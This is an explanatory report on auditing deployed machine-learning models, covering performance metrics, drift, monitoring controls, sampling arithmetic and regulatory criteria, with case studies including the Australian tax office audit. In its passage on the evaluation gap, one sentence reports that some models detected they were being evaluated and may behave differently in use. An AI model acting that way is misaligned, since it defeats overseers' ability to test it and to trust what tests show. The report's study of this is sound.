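# Auditing the Performance of Machine-Learning Models in Use

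## What a performance audit of a deployed model is, and how it differs from testing before release

A performance audit, or governance audit, of a machine-learning model (a program that has learned from past cases to make predictions about new ones) is a structured review of whether the model and the arrangements for running it meet stated criteria. The reviewers are independent of the model's developers. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits the federal government for Parliament, audited the country's tax office in this way and published the results as *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). In May 2024 the tax office had 43 models in production that it had built itself, and the auditors found no evidence that it monitored them in a structured, regular way.

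An audit has four parts. The criterion is the standard against which the auditor judges the evidence. ANAO had three criteria, one of which was whether the tax office was "effectively monitoring, evaluating and reporting on the adoption of AI". The evidence is what the auditor gathers to test the criterion. Here it included the records of 14 models that the tax office built and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. The finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criterion. The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for those 14 models, and they rated the monitoring arrangements "partly effective". The recommendation sets out what should change. ANAO made seven recommendations, and the tax office, which already had a project to monitor all its models by December 2026, agreed to all of them.

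Not everyone would call this an audit. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), which reviews a decade of work by the auditing organisation Eticas, reserves the word for an independent assessment of one specific system that examines its training data, behaviour or effects and documents the findings. Only three of the six Eticas engagements it describes meet that definition. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a looser definition, taken from the Marquand House Collective's book *Auditing AI* (2026), that covers any rigorous, systematic check of the claims, expectations or standards attached to an AI system. The Australian review easily meets the looser definition, which allows audits of the governance around a model, but it is doubtful that it meets the stricter one.

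The disagreement is partly about whether an audit should assess how well the model performs or whether the organisation's monitoring and maintenance would detect and correct a failure. The US Government Accountability Office's framework for auditors, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists performance and monitoring as separate principles, alongside governance and data. The answer to one question is a poor guide to the other. ANAO called its review a performance audit, but it judged the tax office's performance in governing, building and monitoring its AI. In the foreword, the Auditor-General explains that the audit office is still building the skills to test how AI tools operate in practice. The "partly effective" rating is therefore not a grade for the models' accuracy, and all 43 Australian models may be excellent. Equally, a model can perform well when it is audited even if the organisation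 has no means of detecting a later failure.

The organisation that runs the model is responsible for monitoring it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement after a system goes into at least partial operation. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The one that comes closest to what a performance audit needs is "functionality monitoring", which checks that the system continues to work as intended. The auditor reviews these checks and may repeat some of them, but does not take them over.

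### Who audits, and what they get to see

How much an auditor can establish depends heavily on access. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's internals, code and training data. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two and often consists of documents plus supervised testing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches these levels to types of auditor. Internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors typically have grey-box access, and regulators have either white-box or grey-box access. Researchers, campaigners and ordinary users usually have only black-box access.

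Internal auditors therefore see the most, but their weakness is independence. If the product team does the checking itself, Diakopoulos prefers to call it an evaluation rather than an audit. A third-party audit costs more, but according to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) it also earns more trust from stakeholders, especially if it leads to a recognised certificate.

National audit offices get their access from law. ANAO, for example, worked under Australia's Auditor-General Act 1997. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a white paper by the Norwegian, Finnish, German, Dutch and British audit offices, explains that such offices usually examine models through special performance or compliance audits, with some IT auditing because models are part of larger computer systems. Inspectorates and regulators have similar powers over a narrower field. Such access can extend to recalculating a model's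 outputs, as happened with risk-scoring software at the Dutch probation service.

Legal access to records is little help to an auditor if the records don't exist. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) covers an audit by the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, the IRS. Staff told the auditors that they had checked the quality of the data behind the agency's high-impact AI. One of five cases had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation. The staff may have done every check they described, and done it well, but an auditor cannot confirm that without records. The inspector general recommended standard procedures and written records, and the IRS agreed.

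Outside auditors depend on whoever gives them access. An international funder prompted Eticas's audit of a child-welfare model in Latin America, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that this backing gave Eticas broad access to the data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links residents' records across government databases. It could not get access, and published its method and its human rights findings instead.

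Outsiders can usefully check a deployed model with public records alone. US rules let water utilities use a predictive model instead of digging to decide whether a service pipe contains lead, and New York State publishes the method and result for each address. Sohail (2026), in *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification*, screened the 153 localities that had classified at least 100 addresses this way. In 75 of them, the model-based entries all had the same value. Identical entries can be correct, as in a town without lead pipes, and 68 of the 75 localities were consistent with the utility's own physical checks or had too few checks to compare. In the other seven, crews had found lead there. New York City's 43,215 model-based entries include no lead and no unknowns, whereas excavation elsewhere in the city found lead at about one address in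 ten.

Sohail leaves open three explanations. The model may be wrong. The city may send a crew wherever the model is unsure and record the model only for pipes it has cleared, which would be sensible. Or the reporting software may discard the model's uncertainty. Public records cannot settle which explanation is right, and the study gives no accuracy figure. The records can show that the filing falls short of the state's written standard. State guidance allows the value the city used where records show construction after June 1986, but 7,782 of these addresses are in buildings from before 1940, and the installation date is blank for all of them.

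### Reading performance from a table of counts

Most of the common measures of a model's performance are calculated from a single small table. In this invented example, a tax office runs a model over 1,000 claims and then has inspectors check every claim to find out which are faulty. The model gives each claim a probability of being faulty and flags those in the top two probability bands for review.

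| Score band | Predicted probability of a fault | Faulty claims | Sound claims | All claims | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 60 | 20 | 80 | Flags |
| Medium | 22% | 20 | 70 | 90 | Flags |
| Low | 2% | 20 | 810 | 830 | Passes |
| Total | | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | |

*Recall* is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 80 of the 100 faulty claims, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 810 of the 900 sound claims, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true. An inspector who checks all 170 flagged claims will find 80 faulty and 90 sound, so precision is 47%.

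All three depend on the threshold the office chooses. If it flagged only the high band, precision would rise to 75% and recall would drop to 60%. The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one faulty and one sound claim. The faulty claim is in the higher band in 69,000 of these pairs, and both claims are in the same band in 18,800. Counting each tie as half gives 78,400 out of 90,000, an AUC of 0.87.

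*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the 80 claims that the model scored at 75%, 60 (75%) were faulty. The other bands also match closely, so the model is well calibrated. Calibration is separate from ranking. If the model halved every probability, its AUC would stay at 0.87, but it would be badly calibrated.

A model with a high AUC can still miss many cases and raise many false alarms, as the child-welfare model shows. It scored 3.9 million children, with a reported AUC of 0.94. It predicted a child's entry into a protection programme that involves separation from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. At the threshold in use, which flagged the top 5%, Galdon Clavell and Magaard report a recall of 73%, so the model missed roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities separated. Of every 1,000 children, it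 flagged 50, of whom about two were true cases, a precision of around 4%. The AUC does not measure performance at the particular threshold caseworkers use. It is also unaffected by how rare the event is, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the 0.94 as inflated by that rarity. Their advice to tell caseworkers the detection rate still holds.

Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse, using 2,874 records from one hospital. The system predicted a death rate of 31.2% for men and 26.2% for women, while the observed rates were 17.4% and 12.3%. This is very poor calibration, but it was deliberate, because over-prediction keeps missed cases down to 5 or 6%. Whether it counts as a fault depends on whether the audit judges the system by its calibration or by the cases it misses.

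Whether COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants for the risk of reoffending, appeared fair depended on the criterion used. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates (one minus specificity) and found that the tool treated Black defendants worse. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across racial groups. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that analyses of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has specified beforehand what fairness requires. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results has much the same problem.

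### Two kinds of drift

All of these figures describe the cases in the table, but the conditions that produced those cases change. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs a model receives, compared with the data it was trained on. For example, a tax model trained on claims from salaried employees might start to receive thousands from delivery riders who each have three small incomes. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the same inputs now call for a different prediction. If parliament raises the limit on home-office deductions, a claim that exceeded the limit last year is valid this year with the same figures.

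An auditor can detect data drift from the inputs alone, using a family of statistics for that purpose, but the drift may be harmless, since the model might handle delivery riders well. Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, and confirming it requires outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore treats detecting shifted data and detecting worse performance as separate statistical tests, and warns that the outcomes needed for the second are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

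### Why a test result expires

A pre-release test evaluates a model before it enters use, normally on data collected earlier. An audit of a deployed model evaluates the model in real use, together with the software, data feeds and people around it, and differs from a pre-release test in almost every way.

| | Pre-release test | Audit of a model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The model, often on its own | The model with its software, data feeds and users, and the organisation's monitoring |
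| Data | Cases from an earlier period | Cases the model has handled in use |
| Time covered | One point before release | A stretch of real operation |
| Outcomes | Already in hand | Often late, costly or missing |
| Human users | Usually absent or simulated | Present: staff follow, ignore or override the output |
| Question answered | Is this version good enough to release? | Does it still work here, and would the organisation notice if it stopped? |
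| What a pass means | The model met the threshold on the test data | Model and arrangements met the criteria over the period examined |

The simplest reason a test result goes out of date needs no fault in the model. Take the tax model again, with its recall of 80% and specificity of 90%, and suppose that the office adds a clear warning to the online form. The share of faulty claims, known as the base rate, falls from 10% to 2%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the model:

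precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

At a base rate of 10%, the share of flagged claims that are faulty is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. At 2%, it falls to 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%, even though the model has not changed. In a batch of 1,000 claims, 20 are now faulty, and the model flags 16 of them along with 98 sound ones. Inspectors now open about seven files for every fault they find, up from about two.

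Other measures react differently to the same event. The AUC stays at 0.87 because it depends on how the scores of faulty claims compare with those of sound ones, not on how many there are of each. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model gets right, rises from 89% to 89.8%. The scores are no longer well calibrated, since only a little over a third of the claims scored at 75% would now turn out to be faulty. Both kinds of drift have occurred, because the mix of claims has shifted and a claim with given inputs is less likely to be faulty than before. An office that watched only its AUC would therefore miss the problem while its inspectors wasted most of their week. An auditor who saw only the fall in precision might blame the model, even though it ranks claims as well as before and might need only a new threshold or recalibrated scores.

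The example assumes that recall and specificity stay constant, but they may not. A warning on the form probably reduces careless mistakes more than deliberate fraud, and if the model is better at catching careless mistakes, its recall will fall too. Auditors need new outcome data to tell whether that has happened.

Tests can also leave out cases that the model handles in use. The developers of the child-welfare model excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without parental information, from both training and testing, yet the live system scored those children every month. The people who build a model may also define success differently from those who rely on it. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the British audit office (NAO), observes that developers tend to optimise particular numerical measures and are almost never the people who own the model within the decision process.

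The gap between test results and performance in use is even wider for general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evaluation gap" and cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Rao and colleagues add that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

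### What testing before release does better

A pre-release test has its own value because it can stop a bad model before anyone relies on it. By the time a model in use is audited, its decisions have already affected people, and repairs are harder. Vadlamani and colleagues note that corrections to a live system have to happen quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model.

Before release, the tester also controls the cases. A hospital can construct a rare and dangerous combination of symptoms and see how its warning system responds, instead of waiting for a patient to have them. Diakopoulos considers pre-deployment audits particularly necessary for high-risk or rare scenarios for this reason. The tester also has the outcome for every case in the test set. In live use, a tax office mostly inspects the claims its model flagged, so it learns a lot about the model's precision but very little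 about the faulty claims the model missed.

Developers can make testing before release more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method for language models in which the developer takes the opening parts of past user conversations, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and checks those replies for misbehaviour. The developer can then forecast the rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it afterwards with the rate in actual use. The method is weakest for models that operate other software, because a faithful replay may require rebuilding the state of outside systems that have since changed.

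Suppose a company puts each change to its customer-support model through an A/B test, a live experiment that splits users at random between the old version and the new. It finds that pre-release test scores predict the live results well, so it starts releasing changes on the scores alone and runs A/B tests only for those the scores leave in doubt. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that the company has then stopped collecting live results for the releases it trusts the scores to judge. If high scores stopped leading to solved customer problems, the remaining experiments might not reveal it. The paper recommends picking a random fraction of the changes that would have been released on scores alone and running A/B tests on them anyway.

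## The standards an audit measures performance against

An auditor needs a criterion to judge whether a precision of 47% is good or bad. The criterion can come from a law, a regulator's guidance, a voluntary standard or the organisation's own policy. Under most of these, the organisation is supposed to define acceptable performance, write the definition down and check against it, but they rarely specify a figure.

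### Practices and procedures for auditors

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* gives auditors questions to ask and documents to collect for each of its practices. Nine practices cover performance and five cover monitoring. Four of the performance practices concern single components, such as one model or one piece of software, and the other five concern the whole system. Documentation, metrics and assessment occur at both levels, so a table can cover all fourteen practices in eleven rows.

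| Practice | Where it belongs | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Component and system | Catalogue the components; record test methods, metrics and results |
| Metrics | Component and system | Define measures that are precise, consistent and reproducible |
| Assessment | Component and system | Test performance against those measures |
| Outputs | Component | Check that outputs suit the setting in which staff use them |
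| Bias | System | Look for groups of people for whom the system works worse |
| Human supervision | System | Decide how closely people must oversee the system, and write procedures |
| Planning | Monitoring | Plan routine checks at a frequency that fits the use |
| Drift | Monitoring | Set the range of drift that is acceptable |
| Traceability | Monitoring | Record the results of monitoring and any corrections |
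| Ongoing assessment | Monitoring | Check that the system is still useful, and decide when to retire it |
| Scaling | Monitoring | Identify the conditions, if any, for wider use |

There are two levels because a system can be faulty even when its components are sound. A tax office's scoring model may work perfectly while a data feed supplies it with last year's incomes.

For each practice, the auditor collects and reviews documents and interviews the people involved. For the practice of assessing components, the auditor also obtains the model and its code and runs test cases to check whether the results are reproducible and to measure accuracy, precision and recall. This is the only performance or monitoring practice for which GAO has the auditor run the model.

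For drift, the auditor asks whether the organisation has set an acceptable range, whether it based that range on a risk assessment, and how it would detect drift. The monitoring plans and statistical tests should support the answers. For traceability, the auditor collects monitoring results and change logs, then checks whether staff followed the process, whether performance changed over time, and whether anyone corrected any changes. With good records, an auditor can trace a fall in precision from the report that first showed it, through the fix, to the results afterwards.

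GAO uses "model drift" for roughly what others call concept drift, but defines it as a change in the relation between inputs and *predictions* rather than between inputs and outcomes. Read literally, this definition excludes drift in a conventional scoring model that nobody has updated, because such a model always gives the same claim the same score. An auditor should therefore check that the organisation's range also covers the relation between inputs and outcomes.

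The framework sets no acceptable level of performance. GAO leaves the acceptable range of drift to the organisation, which should base it on the component's purpose and risks. It also leaves the frequency of checks open, which is reasonable because models differ in how often they need checking. A detector of fraudulent emails needs more frequent checks than a model that recognises objects in pictures, because fraudsters' tactics change faster than the look of most objects. An auditor can easily report that a tax office has set no range, or has set one without any reasoning. If the office has reasons for a very lax range, the auditor has little basis for challenging it beyond the requirement that the range be "appropriate".

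The last two practices in the table cover problems that may not show up in accuracy figures. One participant in the expert forum behind the framework said that a system trained on 2019 traffic, for example, might have been useless on the empty streets of 2020. Others warned that a system that succeeds in one region may not do so in another with a different population.

### Validation and internal audit in banks

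American banks have had guidance on models since 2011, in a document known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 three bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Validation, the check that a model performs as expected, has three components in the new text:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design of the model, including its assumptions, its data and the tests its developers ran. For a credit model, they might question the use of employment history.
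- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with what happened, for example whether borrowers with a predicted default rate of 5% defaulted at about that rate.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, as when it starts lending to the self-employed.

If outcomes analysis shows persistent deviations outside the bank's own "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

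The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand the model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. Internal auditors separately evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow its policies. They generally do not repeat the validation.

The Federal Reserve says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but adds in a footnote that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner could not fault a bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, but might do so if the omission had led to unsafe lending. Internal auditors are less affected, because once a bank has written the guidance into its own policy, they can use that policy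 as their criterion and hold staff to it.

SR 26-2 also lets the frequency of review vary with the model and its use, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year.

It also leaves out generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks through other software, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's fraud classifier but not its customer-service chatbot. The bank's general risk management should still cover the chatbot, but for now an auditor has to find a criterion for it elsewhere. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

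### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its main performance duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, decide on public benefits, filter job applications or estimate the risk of reoffending. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the text after this year's changes.

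Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must declare the accuracy and the measures used in the instructions for use. Its technical documentation must also give the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, and explain why the measures suit the system. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but an auditor can compare live performance with the figure the provider declared.

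Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must monitor the system in line with the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for audit purposes, since an auditor who visits once a year might find that the deployer has lawfully deleted half the year's logs.

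Article 72 puts a wider duty on the provider, which must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. If fifty hospitals each get two odd results, the provider can see all of them, while a single hospital might think nothing of its own two.

### When the EU duties begin

These duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. It moved the start to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay to late technical standards and a lack of guidance.

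It is less clear whether Article 72 was also postponed. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 15 and 26. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a regulation tracker, lists the article as applying to AI in regulated products from that date.

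The amended text supports this only formally. Article 72 concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules in Article 6 that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The monitoring is also meant to check whether a system still meets requirements that do not yet apply. Article 111 exempts systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The better reading is that Article 72 formally applies but covers no systems before December 2027, so an auditor should not report a breach of it in 2026.

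Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has redesigned the system. A reoffending score that a probation service uses today could therefore stay outside these duties for almost four more years.

### Federal agencies, medical devices and management systems

The White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring and human oversight. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This sanction is much harsher than any in the bank guidance, but the memorandum does not set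 a required level of accuracy either.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines medical AI mainly before it goes on sale. Afterwards, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these reports are unlikely to reveal a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to describe how they would monitor performance in use, and that September it asked the public how best to measure it. Neither document created a general duty to report accuracy. Auditors have a firmer criterion when a manufacturer has a "predetermined change control plan", through which the FDA authorises specified updates in advance. The plan includes the tests that an update must pass, with thresholds set before the results are known.

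ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a voluntary international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and processes. Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires the organisation to decide what to measure, how and when, to keep the results, and to hold internal audits and management reviews. The clause concerns the performance of the management system, so a company could hold a valid certificate while running an inaccurate model, provided that it measures the inaccuracy and deals with it as its own procedures prescribe.

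### Choosing a threshold when no rule gives one

An organisation can derive a threshold from the cost of errors, from the model's performance at approval or from the process the model replaced. These methods can give different thresholds, as the example of the invented tax office shows.

Suppose that an inspection costs the office $100 and that each fault an inspector finds brings in $600. Inspecting a claim is then worthwhile if

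probability of a fault × $600 > $100

which means a probability above about 17%. The medium band, at 22%, clears this and the low band, at 2%, does not, so the office was right to flag the top two bands. The same figure is a minimum for precision. If less than 17% of the flagged claims are faulty, the inspections as a whole lose money.

This happened after the office put a warning on its form. The share of faulty claims fell to 2%, and precision fell to 14%. In a batch of 1,000 claims, the office now spends $11,400 on 114 inspections and recovers $9,600. The medium band causes the loss, because only about one in twenty of its claims is now faulty. If the office flagged only the high band, it would spend about $3,400 and recover $7,200.

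The result of this calculation depends on whose costs the office counts. If it also counts the trouble an inspection causes an honest claimant as a $50 cost, the break-even probability rises to 23%. The medium band would then have failed from the start, and 90 of the original 170 inspections would not have taken place. An auditor can check the arithmetic, but the $50 figure is a policy decision, and the auditor's job is to find out who made it and on what grounds.

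Performance at approval is easier to use because the figures are already on file. The EU's declared accuracy works in much the same way. The organisation needs a tolerance because results vary by chance. If the model's true precision stays at 47%, precision in a batch of 170 flagged claims will still fall below 44% about one time in five, so a tolerance of three points would keep raising false alarms. A bigger weakness is that an approval figure can only show whether a model has got worse. An auditor who held the Latin American child-welfare model to its reported recall would pass it if it still performed at that level, despite the many children it would miss.

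GAO gives some support to comparing a model with the old process, since its governance practices include checking whether a system works better than conventional approaches. If the tax office used to pick claims at random, its inspectors found a fault in 10% of files, and the model's 47% was nearly five times as high. After the warning, random picking would find a fault in 2%, and the model's 14% is seven times as high. But many organisations never measured the old process, and if it was bad, doing better than it is only weak evidence that the model performs well.

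| Criterion | Before the warning | After the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision above the break-even point of 17% | 47% | 14% | Fails |
| Precision close to its value at approval | 47% | 14% | Fails |
| AUC close to its value at approval | 0.87 | 0.87 | Passes |
| Precision compared with random picking | 4.7 times | 7 times | Passes, and has improved |

All four rows describe the same unchanged model, so an auditor should look for a threshold that the office wrote down before it saw the results.

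### Flexible principles or fixed requirements

American bank regulators and the EU both moved towards more flexible standards in 2026. The original AI Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The EU has dropped that requirement so that providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

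The argument for flexibility is that models and their uses differ too much for one rule. The Federal Reserve notes that a practice effective at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. Setting fixed minimums can also penalise good work and distort behaviour. A legal minimum of 40% for precision would have put the tax office in breach just after it had cut faulty claims by four fifths. Before the warning, a minimum of 60% would have pushed the office to flag only the high band, and it would have missed 40 faulty claims in every thousand instead of 20.

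However, an organisation that sets its own standard can set a low one, and outsiders have trouble checking whether it has met a standard that uses a word like "appropriate". Sohail could use public records to fault New York City's lead-pipe filing because the state's guidance named a construction date. If the guidance had asked for "suitable evidence of a building's age", those records would not have settled whether the filing complied.

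The AI Act contains fixed numbers, such as six months for keeping logs and a limit of 15 days for reporting most serious incidents. These numbers concern procedure, and it seems sensible to regulate the procedure for setting thresholds too. A rule could require every organisation to set a threshold before using a model, explain its choice and state what action will follow a breach, while leaving the value open. Auditors would then have definite requirements to check without the regulator having to pick a number for thousands of different models.

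An organisation could still choose a lax threshold. The FDA's change control plans guard against this by requiring the regulator to authorise the tests first, but a bank's thresholds need no outside approval. Such approval is slow and expensive, and hard to justify for a model that forecasts how much cash a branch will need. It is much easier to justify for a model that helps decide who goes to prison or which patient a doctor sees first.

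## Records, interviews and surveys on monitoring and maintenance

A performance threshold is useful only if someone checks the model against it and acts on the result. Auditors call such a routine a *control*, meaning something an organisation does regularly to prevent errors or catch them in time. They begin with a test of design, working out whether the routine would catch a failing model if staff followed it exactly. If it would, they move on to a test of operation, checking whether staff did follow it.

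### Testing the design

The auditor reads the monitoring plan and interviews the people it names. The invented tax office's model normally has a precision of 47%, and its inspections lose money if precision falls below 17%. The middle column of the table shows entries that a usable plan for this model might have, and the right column shows entries that an auditor should reject.

| Part of the plan | Adequate entry | Inadequate entry |
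|---|---|---|
| Measure | Precision among flagged claims, from inspectors' closed files | "Model health" |
| Frequency | Monthly, and after any change to the claim form | "Regularly" |
| Threshold | Investigate below 35%; change what the model flags below 17% | "A significant decline" |
| Owner | The head of claims review, with a named deputy | "The data team" |
| Escalation | To the deputy commissioner if nobody has found the cause in ten working days | None |
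| Retraining | A new version goes live only if it beats the old one on recently inspected claims | "As needed" |
| Retirement | Switch off after two quarters below 17%, and return to random selection | None |

The auditor also asks where the numbers came from. The 35% threshold, for example, allows for chance. If the office flags 170 claims a month and true precision stays at 47%, measured precision will fall below 35% in only about one month in a thousand.

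Interviews help show whether anyone uses the plan. The auditor can ask the owner, then the deputy, what would happen if precision were 30% this month. If their answers differ, the written plan is probably not the one in use. Interviews are weak evidence on their own, though, as the inspector general found at the American tax agency.

Escalation deserves the closest look. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that software now does much of the observing and alerting, while investigating an alert and deciding what to do about it still depend heavily on people. An office can therefore buy a good monitoring tool and still have nobody assigned to respond to its alerts. A participant in the workshops behind the NIST report on monitoring similarly complained that it was unclear what the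 plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

Switching a model off has drawbacks, so a good plan for retiring one names the process that will take over. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Testing the operation

If the plan is sound, the auditor draws a random sample of alerts and follows each one through the records. Suppose that the tax office's report for March puts precision at 14%. The auditor looks for the alert in the log, the name of the person who took it on, and a note of the cause, which was the new warning on the claim form. Next come the decision to flag only the high band, the approval of that decision, and the date on which the new setting went live. Last is the April figure, which should be around 35%. (The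 trigger for an investigation would then need resetting, since the model would be sitting right on it. An auditor should check that somebody noticed.)

The auditor has to decide what counts as a failure before opening the first file. It might be an alert that nobody took on within five days, an alert that staff closed without giving a reason, or a fix whose effect nobody checked. An alert that staff dismissed as a false alarm is not a failure if their reason is sound.

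Suppose the auditor follows 30 alerts and finds no failures. It is tempting to conclude that the control works, but the sample supports a weaker claim. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the office has far more than 30 alerts, the chance that 30 random alerts are all free of failures is

(1 − p)³⁰

With a true failure rate of 5%, this is 21%, so an office that mishandles one alert in twenty would pass about a fifth of the time. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the auditor sets the expression equal to 5% and solves it:

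p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9.5%. An organisation whose monitors raise 2,000 alerts a year might have mishandled up to about 190 of them. This upper limit depends on the sample size and the number of failures found.

| Alerts sampled | Failures found | Highest failure rate compatible with the sample, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
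| 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

Whether 9.5% is good enough depends on how much harm a missed alert can cause. It may be tolerable for a model that picks expense claims to inspect, but it would be alarming for one that warns nurses when patients are deteriorating.

The formula overstates the uncertainty when there are few alerts in total. If the office had only 40 alerts in the year and the auditor found no failures in 30 of them, at most two of the 40 are likely to be failures, because if there were three, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 1%. It is simpler to read all 40. A monthly check produces only twelve reports a year, so the auditor can read all of those too, and will notice if any are missing.

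As well as starting from alerts, the auditor can list the model versions that ran during the year, using the dates on the server, and look for each one in the change log. A version without an entry means that somebody made a change outside the procedure, which a sample drawn from the change log would miss. The auditor can also start from complaints. If thirty taxpayers complained in May about the same wrongly flagged deduction, the auditor can check whether the monitoring reports for May show any sign of the problem. Complaints are a skewed sample, however. Rao and colleagues record a workshop participant's warning that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some people also never learn that they can complain.

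None of this evidence covers months when the model got worse and no alarm went off. To find out whether an alarm would go off, auditors have to test the alarm itself.

### The Australian tax office

In its audit of the tax office, presented to Parliament on 24 February 2025, ANAO looked for these controls and mostly did not find them. The auditors asked the office how it monitored its models, compared the answer with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, and then searched for evidence on the 14 newest models. These included models that estimate how likely a small business is to have left out income, and whether a property someone has just sold was their main home. ANAO's assessment is as of June 2024.

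| What the auditors looked for | Models with it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Technical measures of performance | 1 |
| Monitoring of the effect on results, such as revenue or staff hours | 0 |
| A maintenance plan with triggers for retraining | 1 (in a document that nobody had approved) |
| Training materials for the model's users | 1 |
| Ongoing monitoring of reliability and fairness | 0 |
| A completed evaluation | 1 |

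Ten of the 14 models were unsupervised, which means that they look for patterns in data without any record of the right answers. The tax office told the auditors that technical measures for such models were hard to develop. That is true, but an office can still count how often the cases that such a model picks out lead to a corrected tax return, and the auditors found no monitoring of results for any of the 14. All the models had been in use for less than a year, which is a better excuse for a missing evaluation than for missing monitoring.

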